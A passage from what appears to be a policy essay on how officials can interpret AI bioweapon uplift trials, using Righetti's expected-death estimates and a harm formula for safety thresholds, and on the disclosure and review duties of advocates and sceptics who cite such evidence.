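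A commitment also depends on who can rewrite it. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists four versions of the policy between February and May 2026, the last of which revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. There may have been good reasons for every change. A government rule would be harder to revise, which makes it more credible but slower to correct. Both kinds of commitment should specify what happens if the result is ambiguous, as it usually has been in biology. One sensible answer is to keep reversible safeguards in place, without adding stricter ones, until a better trial has finished.

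### From test results to expected deaths

So far *H* has been an invented number. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to estimate something close to it for attacks in which one person or a group of up to five engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. Righetti broke the risk into six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share defences would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. The estimates came from historical cases, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and forecasts.

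An uplift trial measures a change in only one or two of these quantities. Righetti considered models that would enable an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a complex virus, and would also help people write plans that RAND's kind of expert panel would call satisfactory. With no new safeguards, the estimates changed as follows:

| | Without such models | With such models |
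|---|---|---|
| **Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti** | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| **Expected deaths per year, Righetti** | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| **Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers** | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| **Expected deaths per year, reviewers** | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, and the reviewers were six subject experts and five forecasters with very good records. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. If officials thought it 20% likely that models had reached this level, a safeguard that removed a tenth of the extra damage would be worth

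0.20 × 0.10 × $100 billion = $2 billion a year

The true figure could be many times higher or lower, since the top of Righetti's range for deaths with such models is about 250 times the bottom. Much of the uncertainty is about how many people would try. Righetti assumes that the rate among science graduates would double, from about 3 to 6 in every hundred million a year, an assumption no laboratory trial can test.

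The method makes trials easier to interpret because it specifies a gain in percentage points. In Active Site's trial, a rough 95% interval for the difference in success at the core tasks runs from 10 points worse with models to 7 points better, so a gain of 10 points looks unlikely for those participants and models. Most participants were undergraduates, not graduates, and they had only eight weeks. But the core tasks were only part of the work, so the trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 had not reached Righetti's threshold. The same trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate. Which result matters depends on the decision, and advocates on either side can easily choose the one that suits them.

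Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used a similar approach to look for a common minimum standard for AI companies. They define the extra harm from AI as

(attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

and multiply it by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. They worked out illustrative figures for hacking. For biology they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number as a minimum standard.

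Righetti's estimates and this refusal are compatible. A very uncertain estimate can be enough to show that a cheap safeguard is worthwhile, because the safeguard's benefits exceed its cost across most of the range. But the estimate is much too uncertain to set a threshold that determines whether a release is allowed. Officials could usefully ask for the whole range, check whether their decision changes within it, and fund research on whichever quantity would change the decision.

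### What advocates owe the people they warn

Officials hear about tests from people who usually want them to act. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 public comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who present evidence that favours a particular policy, from "honest brokers", who try to widen the choice of policies. Commenters of every type cited their own work, and a small group of organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations. Roughly half of the research that commenters cited was in preprints, and the MIT and hackathon papers were also preprints.

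Issue advocacy is legitimate, and an organisation that has done the only study of a subject has to cite itself. But in 2023, officials could easily mistake advocacy for a neutral finding. Advocates could prevent most of these mistakes by accepting a few duties.

Anyone who reports the result of an uncontrolled test should also say what comparison is missing. The abstract of the MIT paper could have done this in one sentence: "We did not test whether students could have found this information without chatbots." Anyone who cites the result in a policy paper or in testimony should include the same caveat.

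Findings and recommendations belong in separate documents, or at least under separate headings, because they need different evidence. A reader could accept the hackathon team's finding about safeguards and still reject compulsory insurance for developers. When a paper combines the two, readers who doubt the recommendation also come to doubt the finding, which in this case was good.

Advocates should also disclose who paid for the work, which other studies the same funder supported, and whether any author had already promoted the recommended remedy. Readers shouldn't have to learn from a critic's blog post that one funder paid for much of the evidence.

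Critics are most useful before the data come in. A sceptic who helped design the hackathon would have had good reason to insist on a comparison group with only a search engine. Better still, both sides could write down in advance what result would change their minds, making it much harder to explain the result away.

Secret evidence, such as the results Anthropic gave officials privately in 2023, needs a different kind of check. A government could give a few independent biologists and statisticians security clearance to see the questions, answers and scores, and ask them to publish only whether the data support the stated conclusion. Anthropic's current policy partly does this by requiring, in certain circumstances, that outside experts without major conflicts of interest review its risk reports with few or no redactions. Since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve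 the choice of reviewers. This is better than no review, but reviewers chosen by a government would be more convincing, especially if the conclusion helped the company or hurt its competitors.

Sceptics have the same duties as advocates. A company that calls its model harmless, or a commission that treats a small study's null result as proof of safety, should state what the study it relies on could have missed and who paid for it.

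Most of these duties would delay a warning very little. Adding a sentence about the control group or a note about funding takes minutes, though consulting critics may take weeks and a review of secret data could take months. A delayed warning about a pandemic could do far more harm than an exaggerated one, so if advocates believe that a danger is immediate, they should warn officials at once, call the evidence provisional, and let the review follow.

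A harder version of the objection is that careful warnings are easier to ignore. Officials are busy, and a box of test tubes gets their attention more easily than a list of limitations. Some candid advocates will lose influence, at least for a while, to rivals who are less candid. But an official who needs only a 2% probability to commission a study should still be willing to commission it after hearing every caveat. If officials stop supporting a proposed restriction once they learn that there was no control group, the evidence was too weak to justify that restriction.
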